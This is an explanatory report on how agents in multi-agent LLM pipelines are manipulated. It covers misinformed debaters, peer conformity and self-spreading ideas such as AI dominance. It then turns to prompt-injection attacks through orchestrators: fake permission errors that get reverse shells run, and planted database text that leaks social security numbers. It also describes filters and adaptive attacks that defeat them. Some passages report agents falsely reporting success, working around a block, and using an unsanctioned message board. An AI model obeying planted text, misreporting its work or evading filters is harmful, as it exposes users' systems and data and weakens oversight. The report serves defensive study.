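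Three agents then debated, with only one of them misinformed. When it and another agent disagreed, the misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter. It did more damage because it disagreed more often and because of when it spoke. Other agents adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0–17% when it spoke first. These debates used only passages that two other models had judged effective, so the results apply to effective falsehoods rather than average ones.

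Research on deliberate persuasion between agents goes back at least to 2024, when Tianjie Ju and colleagues studied how manipulated agents could spread false knowledge through a community, a study that Becker and colleagues cite as a forerunner. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed one agent trained to persuade among three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B and tested them on 400 difficult exam questions. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, compared with 43% under the strongest earlier attack. A monitoring model flagged the new persuader in only 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the earlier attack. The new persuader was probably hard to flag because its messages contained arguments, as messages in a debate normally do.

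Agreement among several agents also puts pressure on a model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed a model the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. Across 12 openly available models and nine tasks, the model switched from its own answer to the group's in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when labels placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when labels placed them in another. Meaningless labels also had an effect, with peers from "Group Green" swaying a model in "Group Blue" in only 4.2% of trials. The model had not checked anything and would presumably discount a correct answer from Group Green as well, so the lower rate doesn't reflect better judgement.

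In classic experiments with people, a single honest dissenter reduces conformity. In Soffer and colleagues' trials, a peer from the model's own group who gave the right answer made no clear difference when the rest of that group was wrong. When the dissenter came from the other group, conformity to the wrong majority rose to 21.4%. Asking the model to reason step by step worked better, halving the basic rate to 6.7%. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) adds that wrong agreement among peers pulls models away from right answers more effectively than right agreement corrects wrong ones.

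Repetition can also create confidence that no agent had at the start. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. They began almost evenly split, each between 55% and 63% confident. Over three rounds, agents repeated a plausible but weak explanation, that the spiders head for the nearest cover, and it gained support each time. The group ended up agreeing on the wrong answer, and one agent went from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one.

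An agent can adopt a whole outlook from another agent, just as it can adopt a single fact. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with a cause to promote into a team of six that was supposed to write software. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale conservation and began writing code to translate whale calls. Harmful causes spread less easily. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The texts behind these causes also urged agents to recruit others, so they were in part disguised instructions.

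The message sometimes changed from the one the first agent had promoted. In a longer chain, where agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings, a message about dependence on American technology turned into one about dependence on the Linux operating system. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. But a warning about self-spreading ideas is unlikely to help against the recall claim, because that claim looks like an ordinary finding.

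### Can a preference travel through unrelated text?

In subliminal learning, a model passes on a preference through text that, unlike the messages above, has no apparent connection to what it influences. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) describes the standard example, from 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to prefer owls and have it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced the effect with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model.

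For this effect to occur, the student has to train on the teacher's output, which changes the student's weights. Reading the numbers as input isn't enough. Teacher and student also normally have to be the same underlying model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the classic effect does not carry over to different student models, but describes an exception in which even an unrelated model can pick up a hidden aim from training examples selected for how well they fit that aim. The agents in a running pipeline don't train on each other's messages, so the effect can't occur there unless a developer later uses the logs as training data.

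A weaker version works without training. In subliminal prompting, unrelated words or numbers in a model's input bias its answers towards a concept. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) primed one agent this way and measured the effect on a network of six agents, arranged in two different patterns. The bias weakened as it moved from agent to agent but did not disappear.

The mechanism remains unsettled. One proposed explanation is that a model links particular numbers to particular animals. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* tested that link. In two Qwen models, which split a number into several tokens, the link at first seemed to be reversed, but the reversal disappeared in comparisons between numbers of the same length. This result corrects how the link is measured and is not a failed replication of the effect. An attacker who wants to convey something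 specific, such as that supplier B has recalled its product, can do it more simply with a plain false statement, which can also convey far more information.

Agents can also pass on a preference through feedback. *Contagion Networks* (2026) considers agents that grade one another's work. If one agent prefers step-by-step answers and gives them higher marks, the others may adopt that style and reward it in turn. The preference can spread through the whole group or fade, depending on who grades whom.

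### What openness is worth

Making agents harder to persuade can reduce manipulation, but agents that ignored each other would have no reason to work together. The analyst, for example, has not read the offers and depends on the reader for every price. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a ψ of zero would protect the analyst completely but leave it with whatever it believed before the work began. Abedini and colleagues found that making honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive generally reduced attacks, but they warn that stubborn agents may fail to agree when they should. A stubborn agent that is honestly mistaken also pulls the group towards its mistake.

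Becker and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number misinformed under each method. When no agent was misinformed, the two methods were indistinguishable in 16 of 18 comparisons. When one agent in three was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the simple vote, and on moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points under voting rules. In a simple vote, the other two agents would have outvoted the misinformed one, but in a debate it had a chance to persuade them.

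When most of the agents were misinformed, debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points over the simple vote, or 29 if the group took the last speaker's answer instead of voting at the end. Two of the three models benefited on every task, while Llama 3.3 benefited on only some. A vote can't correct a wrong majority, but discussion gives the agents a chance to notice that the false passage conflicts with something they know.

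Agents can sometimes resist misleading information while staying open to accurate information. Ju and colleagues retrained the honest agents to keep their original answers when the persuader attacked, which largely removed the effect of both the new attack and the strongest earlier one. Becker and colleagues achieved partial protection by adding one sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, this warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. In contrast, the general warnings that Peigné and colleagues tested made agents refuse harmless requests. Doubting a piece of information seems to interfere less with an agent's work, perhaps because the agent can still do its job.

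Adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy for two of the models. The researchers attribute this to timing, since the agents had already stated their answers when the list arrived. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends that agents check a peer's answer against the input rather than treat it as a vote. That would catch a reader that had misquoted an offer but not the false recall, because an analyst that went back to the offers would find the same claim there.

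At least one agent needs information that supplier C did not write. In Becker and colleagues' debates, one agent with a true passage produced 48–81% of the improvement that three such agents produced on commonsense questions, and 27–50% on factual questions. An agent that could look up supplier B in a public register of product recalls could help the group in the same way, but only if the other agents were willing to change their answers.

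## Does a central orchestrator contain manipulation or pass it on?

In a hub, supplier C's text can get from the reader to the analyst or the mailer only through the orchestrator, which is the main security argument for the arrangement. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument before attacking it. Only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system. Each subagent works alone and doesn't know that the others exist, so a compromised reader can't write to the mailer. A developer can also inspect all the traffic at a single point. But the whole system then depends on the orchestrator being reliable.

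In Abedini and colleagues' experiments with stubborn agents, a lying agent did the least damage in an outer position and the most at the hub, which fits both parts of this argument. But their agents only exchanged opinions on multiple-choice questions. In a working pipeline, a subagent's report can also cause the orchestrator to act, with powers that the subagent lacks.

### What a security checkpoint has to be

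Computer security has had a standard for such a checkpoint since 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that any user might be malicious and described a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions: programs can't bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. If it is too large to test, nobody can know whether it meets the other two conditions.

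An orchestrator sees all the traffic only if the subagents have no other way to reach one another. The shared files in OpenAI's system are one such way, and agents can also find channels that nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which covers an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. Closing such channels is ordinary engineering work and doesn't depend on the orchestrator's judgement.

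*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published three years after Anderson's work, added that a system that checks every request needs a foolproof way to identify its source. An orchestrator may know for certain that a report came from the reader and still not know that supplier C wrote the sentence in it that asks for an email.

A language model fails the tamper-proof condition because everything in its input influences its next decision. In the simplest protected machine that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a hardware register confines each program to its own part of the memory. Only the supervisor program can change the register, and the hardware recognises the supervisor by a single bit that ordinary programs can't set for their own use. Nothing a program writes in its own memory affects this check. An orchestrator model has no such bit to separate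 the developer's instructions from the subagents' reports, which it reads in the same input, so an attacker can tamper with it by getting a persuasive sentence into a report.

A language model is also far too large to verify. Anderson applied the size condition to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, and judged that nobody could test it completely. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, and researchers have no way to establish how it will respond to every possible report. Testers can attack the model, but Anderson warned against relying on that too. He argued that if hired attackers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown.

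An orchestrator written in ordinary code can be small and hard to tamper with, as long as it doesn't base its decisions on what the agents write. But even a perfect reference monitor wouldn't stop the false recall claim, because it checks whether a program may read a file and can't check whether the file is true. The three conditions are a standard for stopping unauthorised actions, so they apply much more to smuggled instructions than to misleading content.

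### The confused deputy

The fake permission error that Triedman and colleagues devised lets an attacker use the orchestrator's authority to get a program run. The code-running agent receives a normal order from the orchestrator, with no sign that it originated with an attacker. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988, and Triedman and colleagues describe it as laundering the attacker's request.

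In their main test, the user asks about a web page that leads the agents to download a malicious file. The file contains a reverse shell, a program that gives the attacker's computer command-line control of the user's. The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building agents, using three fake error messages and two wordings of the user's request. They did 60 runs for each combination of orchestrator and model. They altered the code-running agent so that it recorded each success instead of running the program.

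When a user openly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. But systems built on GPT-4o ran one in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator, when the request came through the web page. Three prompt injection templates from earlier research worked in at most 1% of runs. That comparison probably favours the new attack, because the researchers designed the false errors for systems like these and used the older templates unchanged.

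Some agents recognised the danger, but the system ran the program anyway. In one run on the Crew AI framework, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a dummy file, read that, noticed it wasn't what the user wanted, and then ran the real one. In a run on Microsoft's AutoGen framework, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it.

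In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent noticed the threat and put warnings inside the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which acted on that report and told it to go ahead. An outright refusal can also fail, because it looks much like any other obstacle to an orchestrator that is trying to complete the user's request.

### Central orchestrator or fixed order

If the orchestrator's flexibility is the weakness, a fixed order of agents might be safer. Triedman and colleagues compared three arrangements in AutoGen. Magentic-One has a manager model that keeps a written ledger of the task, Selector has a manager model but no ledger, and in round-robin the agents take turns in a set order. The table shows how often each arrangement ran the attacker's program.

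| Attack and arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| Web page, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| Web page, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Local file, Magentic-One | 97% | 35% | 97% | 3% | 58% |
| Local file, Selector | 95% | 70% | 70% | 20% | 64% |
| Local file, round robin | 87% | 68% | 77% | 0% | 58% |

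The means here come from the per-model rates. The paper's printed averages for the web page attack, 58%, 64% and 58%, match its per-model rates for the local file instead, so the researchers seem to have swapped the two sets. The printed averages suggest that the fixed order did as well as Magentic-One against the web page, when it actually did worst.

Neither design is consistently safer. The fixed order did worse than Magentic-One against the web page on three of the four models, but better against the local file on three of the four. When a single web page contained both the false error and the program, the rates were 22% for each of the two managers and 19% for the fixed order.

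These tests compare ways of choosing the next agent. They largely don't test whether a hub can contain manipulation by isolating agents from one another, because in all three arrangements each agent could see part of what the others had written and done. With the fixed order, the code-running agent always got a turn, so the planted request could reach it without an orchestrator.

In most of the Crew AI tests, attacks succeeded more often with a more capable orchestrator. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, with the subagents unchanged, raised the attack success rate in seven of eight comparisons, with the largest increase from 17% to 62%. Triedman and colleagues suggest that more advanced orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably, just as they do multi-step tasks. All of these models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current systems. A newer model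 may be better at recognising that an instruction to run a file doesn't belong in an error message.

### One planted text and several agents

Naik and colleagues tested a hub closer to the ideal. Its subagents didn't know about one another, and its database had access controls. A database agent translated questions into SQL, and a notification agent sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had the necessary privileges.

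The attacker had no such privileges, so asking the system directly would not have worked. Instead, she put a text in the department field of the public table. When a privileged user later asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent read the text. If the attack worked, the agent fetched the social security numbers and told the orchestrator to send them to the attacker's address, and the orchestrator passed the task to the notification agent.

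The subagents' ignorance of one another did little to stop this. The database agent had no information about the email agent and didn't need any, because one of the planted texts was a demand for the list of numbers, with an instruction to send it to a certain address. The orchestrator supplied the missing information about which subagent could send email. It had standing instructions to verify the agents' responses, but also to plan, delegate and produce a polished answer.

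The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the database's layout and one for an attacker who didn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers went to the correct address. The table gives the expected number of user queries per leak (runs divided by leaks) as a range over the three database sizes.

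| Model in every role | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

The figure of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini appears as 13 elsewhere in the paper. All five models date from 2025, so the rates may be out of date, but the differences between them are instructive. Hiding the database's layout from the attacker helped only modestly. The figures are averages over ten wordings, and a real attacker would use the best one. Against GPT-4.1, texts that dictated a rigid output format almost never worked, while a text that combined several tactics needed only 10 to 17 queries even when the attacker didn't know the layout.

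Naik and colleagues calculate that one leak in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each employee makes one query a day, has access to the private data and happens to bring up the planted text, so five days is pessimistic for most companies. The attacks also made the systems answer the user's actual question correctly less often, in as few as 62% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which might lead someone to investigate.

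To isolate the orchestrator's effect, the researchers compared the database agent alone with the same agent behind an orchestrator. Neither set-up could send email, so the planted text was an instruction to put the private data in the public table, where the attacker could read it. In 23 of 30 comparisons, a leak took fewer queries with the orchestrator than without it. Many of the differences were small, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the orchestrator usually made no difference or helped a little. The largest reliable change was for GPT-4.1 when the attacker didn't know the layout. A leak then took 167 to 250 queries without the orchestrator and 42 to 63 with it. The researchers don't explain this drop, but one possible reason is that the orchestrator was instructed to follow up on unclear responses, which would give the planted text a second chance to work.

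Claude Sonnet 4, which never leaked data by email, did leak it in this version. With an orchestrator, the attacker needed 9 to 12 queries when it knew the layout. In one email run, the model called the text a malicious injection and ignored it. When a nearly identical text asked it to copy data instead, it called the text a "blocking message" and tried to work around it. The researchers suspect that training had made the model wary of suspicious email addresses. If so, its perfect record in the main test is due more to recognising that one warning sign than to a general ability to recognise planted instructions.

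### A stronger model at the hub

A developer on a budget might use the most resistant model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as subagents. Naik and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the subagents. The attacker needed between 6 and 16 queries to cause a leak, depending on the size of the database and what the attacker knew. When GPT-4.1 mini filled every role, the attacker needed 4 to 9, so the stronger orchestrator made the attack only slightly harder.

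The researchers attribute this to paraphrasing. GPT-4.1 mini, as the database agent, restated the planted demand in its own words, so the orchestrator received a request from a subagent with no direct sign of malicious intent. The researchers didn't test this explanation by showing Claude the original wording when it was the orchestrator. But the explanation is plausible, because Claude had recognised the original as malicious when it was the database agent.

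In Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory, a manager agent similarly turned a hostile message into what looked like a routine order. Rewriting a message removes the evidence a careful reader would need, so an orchestrator that inspects all traffic may still never see the attacker's words. Any filter that examines messages only after a subagent has rewritten them will have the same problem.

The opposite arrangement was much safer. With GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, four of the six conditions produced no leaks, and the other two took 84 and 250 queries to produce one. This is one experiment with two models, and it changed the notification agent's model along with the database agent's. Still, it suggests that the agent that first reads outside text most needs a resistant model. In the supplier pipeline, that agent is the reader, which is also an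 obvious place to save money with a cheaper model because extracting prices is a simple job.

### Accepting a single unverified result

The orchestrators in these attacks acted on what a single subagent reported. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this behaviour in ordinary work. They examined 147 recorded runs on two sets of research and programming tasks, in which people had already labelled 836 errors. In 78 of the runs (53.1%), they found what they call consensus poisoning, in which an orchestrator treats a single result as final without checking it against another.

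Nobody attacked these systems, so the figure counts openings for an attack, and it is probably too high even for that. In Bappy and colleagues' example, the orchestrator planned four searches, carried out none of them and answered from memory, with the words "I know from the literature". That is poor work, but the orchestrator can't have trusted a subagent too much, because it hadn't called one. The programming runs used only one agent, so they couldn't involve too much trust in a subagent either. Bappy and colleagues also infer that existing evaluations miss the weakness, because all 147 runs had received a perfect security score. But one would also expect a perfect score when there was no attack to detect.

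In a separate experiment, the researchers staged attacks on a simulated pipeline of ten agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. They fed the orchestrator poisoned plans and forged approvals from the two agents assigned to review the work. It committed to the result without verification in 79% to 83% of runs. The pipeline seldom recovered from any of the four kinds of attack, and the best recovery rate was 22%. The ranking of the four is less certain, because the paper's text calls instructions planted in web content the most effective but gives the lowest rates for them, 61% to 72%.

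Bappy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the structure of the pipeline and not on the model, because attacks succeeded at similar rates on all three models. Naik and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule, since their five models ranged from no leaks to one leak in every four queries. The results probably differ because the attacks did. Bappy and colleagues used a forged approval, so the attacker didn't first have to get an agent to obey a planted command. Naik and colleagues' planted text worked only if the database agent obeyed it, and some models were much harder to fool than others.

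### Why hierarchies coped best with faulty agents

Not all the evidence counts against a central agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six existing systems and measured how much worse the final results became. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging other models' answers.

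Hierarchical systems, in which one agent sits above the others, lost 5.5% of their performance on average. Flat systems, in which the agents talk as equals, lost 10.5%, and linear chains lost 23.7%. The paper's conclusion instead gives hierarchical losses of 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods, so the size of the hierarchies' advantage is uncertain. It is more certain that they lost the least, because the ranking was the same under both methods and on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

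Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the higher-level agent seeing more than one answer. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two agents debate a question and a judge decides. If one debater is faulty, the judge can still compare its answer with the other's. In the linear chains, only the faulty agent wrote the code, so the agents after it had no other version to compare it with.

The comparison rests on only two systems of each type, which also differed in their roles and number of agents. Another experiment suggests that checking matters more than having a central agent. In one of the linear chains, a faulty coder cut the success rate on programming tasks from 76.2% to about 42%. When the researchers told each agent that it could challenge the work it received, the rate rose to about 71% without the addition of a central agent.

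Even so, the systems were poor at catching some kinds of mistake. In all six systems, when an agent left a bug in the code but added a comment saying it had fixed the bug, the other agents accepted the code. As in the attacks on orchestrators, the agents trusted a false statement about the work over the work itself. Conspicuous errors sometimes improved the results, because they prompted a second look that also caught older mistakes, but an attacker would try to avoid conspicuous errors.

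Faults higher up also did more harm. In one linear and one flat system, the researchers introduced faults into either the agent that assigned the work or the agent that carried it out. The success rate on programming tasks was 4 to 5 percentage points lower when the assigning agent was faulty, because the other agent's job was to follow its instructions.

These findings don't contradict the attacks on orchestrators, because the central agents had different information and powers. Huang and colleagues' judge saw rival answers to the same question, and a bad answer could only lower a score. In the attacks by Triedman and Naik and their colleagues, the orchestrator usually depended on one subagent's account of a file or database, and it could respond by having a program run or an email sent.

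Both situations can arise in the supplier pipeline. If three readers extract supplier B's price separately and one misreads it, the orchestrator can spot the odd figure. If a single reader reports that an offer won't open without some extra step, the orchestrator has no second report to compare it with. Using three readers would help in that case only if the planted text didn't fool all of them. All three would still repeat the false recall claim.

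## Can the orchestrator clean messages by filtering or rewriting them?

If the orchestrator can't safely read everything its subagents send, a developer can try to sanitise the messages by blocking, trimming or rewriting them before the next agent reads them. AG2, an open-source agent framework, already has tools for this. Its *Safeguards* documentation describes a policy file that lists pairs of senders and recipients, with a check and a response for each pair. The check uses either ordinary code to search the message for a pattern or a language model to examine it. The system can then replace the whole message with a notice, mask part of it or only issue a warning.

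AG2's example is a hospital assistant that texts reminders to patients. One rule masks phone and social security numbers in messages from the data analyst to the planner. Another has a model check the output of the tool that writes the texts. In the example, that output ends with a planted instruction to send patient data to an outside address. The model detects the instruction and the system blocks the whole text, so the patient doesn't get the reminder. Anyone able to plant such an instruction could use the safeguard to stop reminders.

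### Patterns and length limits

A pattern rule compares characters with a template, which works well for text with a fixed form, such as a phone number. Reid and colleagues recommend filtering out text that resembles known injections and stripping invisible text and tags from web pages. Stripping would remove a command that supplier C had hidden in white letters on a white background, but not one written as a normal sentence. One of AG2's sample patterns searches for the exact opening words of the planted order and the attacker's exact address, so a reworded order with a new address would get through. An attacker can't persuade a pattern rule to ignore a match, because the code doesn't interpret the text.

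A length limit, set in characters or tokens, stops an agent from burying the recipient's instructions under a mass of text. It doesn't stop a short command, or a false claim like the one about supplier B's recall, which fits in one sentence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that got past a trained detector with two sentences about a company policy on deleting tracking files.

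Even simple rules can get a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) tested 55 attacks on two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. Without protection, 20% to 30% of attempts succeeded. They tried a coordinator agent that screened requests before the main model read them, and a guard agent that checked the main model's answers. Each reduced the rate to 0%, but so did a list of patterns drawn from the same attack set. Because a filter can pass this test by memorising the attacks, the results don't show whether the agents would recognise a new one. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt. They also write that legitimate requests still worked, but give no figures.

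### Trained classifiers

A classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless texts and known attacks. It scores each new text by how closely the text resembles the attacks, so it can catch rewordings that a pattern misses. Because it doesn't carry out instructions, an attacker can't simply tell it to approve a message, but he can keep rewording the message until it scores low enough to pass.

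Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, did this on a large scale. They attacked twelve published defences of various kinds and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates for most of the twelve were originally reported as near zero. Four of the defences were classifiers. An automated search proposed new wordings and received the classifier's score and verdict after each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

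Supplier C wouldn't normally see a buyer's filter scores. But of the four classifiers, only Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker who guessed which of the others a buyer used could practise on his own copy. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers in a competition with over 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful. A classifier strict enough to reject them would also reject many ordinary messages, and existing classifiers do this too often. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted commands. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 83% of the tasks without a classifier and 41% with one. On a second set of tasks, simulated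 customer conversations, completion fell from 52% to 7%.

### A second model as judge

A general-purpose language model can consider a sentence's purpose in a message as well as its wording. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defence in which such a model removes any injected commands it finds before the agent reads the text. The paper reports an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo and describes the defence as robust against adaptive attacks.

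Bhagwatkar and colleagues got a very different result with a three-stage attack on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks. They began with standard planted commands, of which 8% succeeded against PromptArmor. Where those failed, they tried prepared texts that disguised the command as trustworthy background information, which added 64 percentage points. In the last stage, a model used information about the defence to refine the text over ten rounds, adding 3.5 points for a total of 75.5%. Most of the successful attacks therefore came from disguised texts that had not yet been adapted to PromptArmor.

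The judge also has the same weakness as the agents it protects, because it has to read the attacker's text. A defence called Data Sentinel uses this weakness to detect attacks. It tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word. Nasr and colleagues got around it with texts that redefined the terms of the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The model still repeated the secret word, but then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model.

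MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the text it was reading rather than from the user. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how it works. With that information, the search found commands that took effect only when the agent was not summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

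### Rewriting and summarising

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, the Sanitizer, goes further than deleting suspicious passages by having a model rewrite the text a tool returns, leaving out any planted commands. The model is also given the user's task. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the Sanitizer reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate from 58% to 0%. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 74% of the tasks, down from 83% without the Sanitizer. The researchers examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed and found that the Sanitizer had deleted necessary information in two, while the agent had made its own mistakes in the other seven.

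The researchers don't regard the 0% as proof of security because, they argue, the standard attacks are too easy to recognise, often from their formatting. The Sanitizer let through 30% of the three-stage attacks, less than half PromptArmor's rate. This is perhaps because a judge has to find a command before removing it, whereas the Sanitizer rewrites the whole text.

Rewriting is riskier than deleting if an attacker steers the model that does it. A steered rewriter can put anything in the message, while a judge that can only delete text could at worst leave a command in or remove something useful. The developer can give the rewriter no tools, so that it can do harm only through what it writes.

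Rewriting can also change a message's form without removing the harm. In a case from *MAS-Guard* (2026), a planted instruction made a programming agent put a private person's name in a copyright comment. A rewriting guard reduced the agent's message to pure code, but the comment was part of the code, so the name was still sent.

Paraphrasing works best against commands that depend on exact wording. For instance, a paraphrase that dropped the copying instruction would stop Lee and Tiwari's self-replicating text. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a paraphrasing layer between agents. But most commands work through their meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves.

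Suppose supplier C's offer asks the buyer to "validate" the quotation by sending the competing prices to a certain address. An orchestrator that summarises this faithfully might tell the mailer to send the prices there to complete validation. The rewriting would remove any odd formatting or suspicious urgency, and the mailer would receive a clear order from the component that normally instructs it. In Naik and colleagues' tests, a subagent's paraphrase similarly seems to have kept a stronger orchestrator from noticing a planted demand.

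What the rewriter keeps therefore depends heavily on its instructions. If told to preserve everything important, it will probably keep the request for validation. Instructions to extract only prices and delivery terms will probably make it drop the request, along with a useful warning that the price excludes customs duty. The filter should also run before the reader, when it can still examine supplier C's own words.

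### Newer tests with attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one with less. They gave a language model six rounds to improve a planted text, telling it only how often each version had succeeded and not which defence it faced. The table shows their results on GPT-4o-mini alongside Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results on the office-chat tasks. The two tests used different tasks and attackers, so filters can be compared only within the same test.

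| Filter | Method | Standard attacks | Stronger attacks | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Rewriting model | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| PromptArmor | Judge that deletes | 8% | 75.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Sanitizer | Rewriting model | 0% | 30% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |

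These rates depend on both the filter and the agent behind it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the stronger attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. When there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of tasks that every model completed by a quarter to a half.

Attack success also depended heavily on the user's request. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the request specified the whole action, and 54% when it left the action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". In the second case, the planted command could pass as an ordinary list item, so a filter had nothing to detect. An orchestrator is in a similar position when it does whatever a subagent reports as the next necessary step.

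The classifiers and target models in these tests are not the newest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, tested current models with all outside filters switched off. These results still matter for filtering, because a judge or rewriter is also a model reading hostile text. In each of 100 scenarios, sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them to make a model call an unrelated tool. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one scenario.

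A judge might do better than these figures suggest, because it is told to expect an attack and has no tools to misuse. The planted commands were also harmless, so the models couldn't rely on recognising danger. But resistance depended heavily on which model was attacking. When three weaker Gemini models led the attack, Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. Attackers running on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 got through in about 3% of scenarios, and those running on Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13%. A filter that passes today's tests may therefore fail when attackers get a better model.

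In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's external defences on. Their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts per scenario. They report no matching run with the defences off, so the result doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

### How small error rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

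1 − (1 − p)^k

A filter that stops 99% of attempts lets each one through with probability p = 0.01. An attacker then has an even chance of getting through after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. Sending a few hundred emails costs almost nothing, so the filter is unlikely to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

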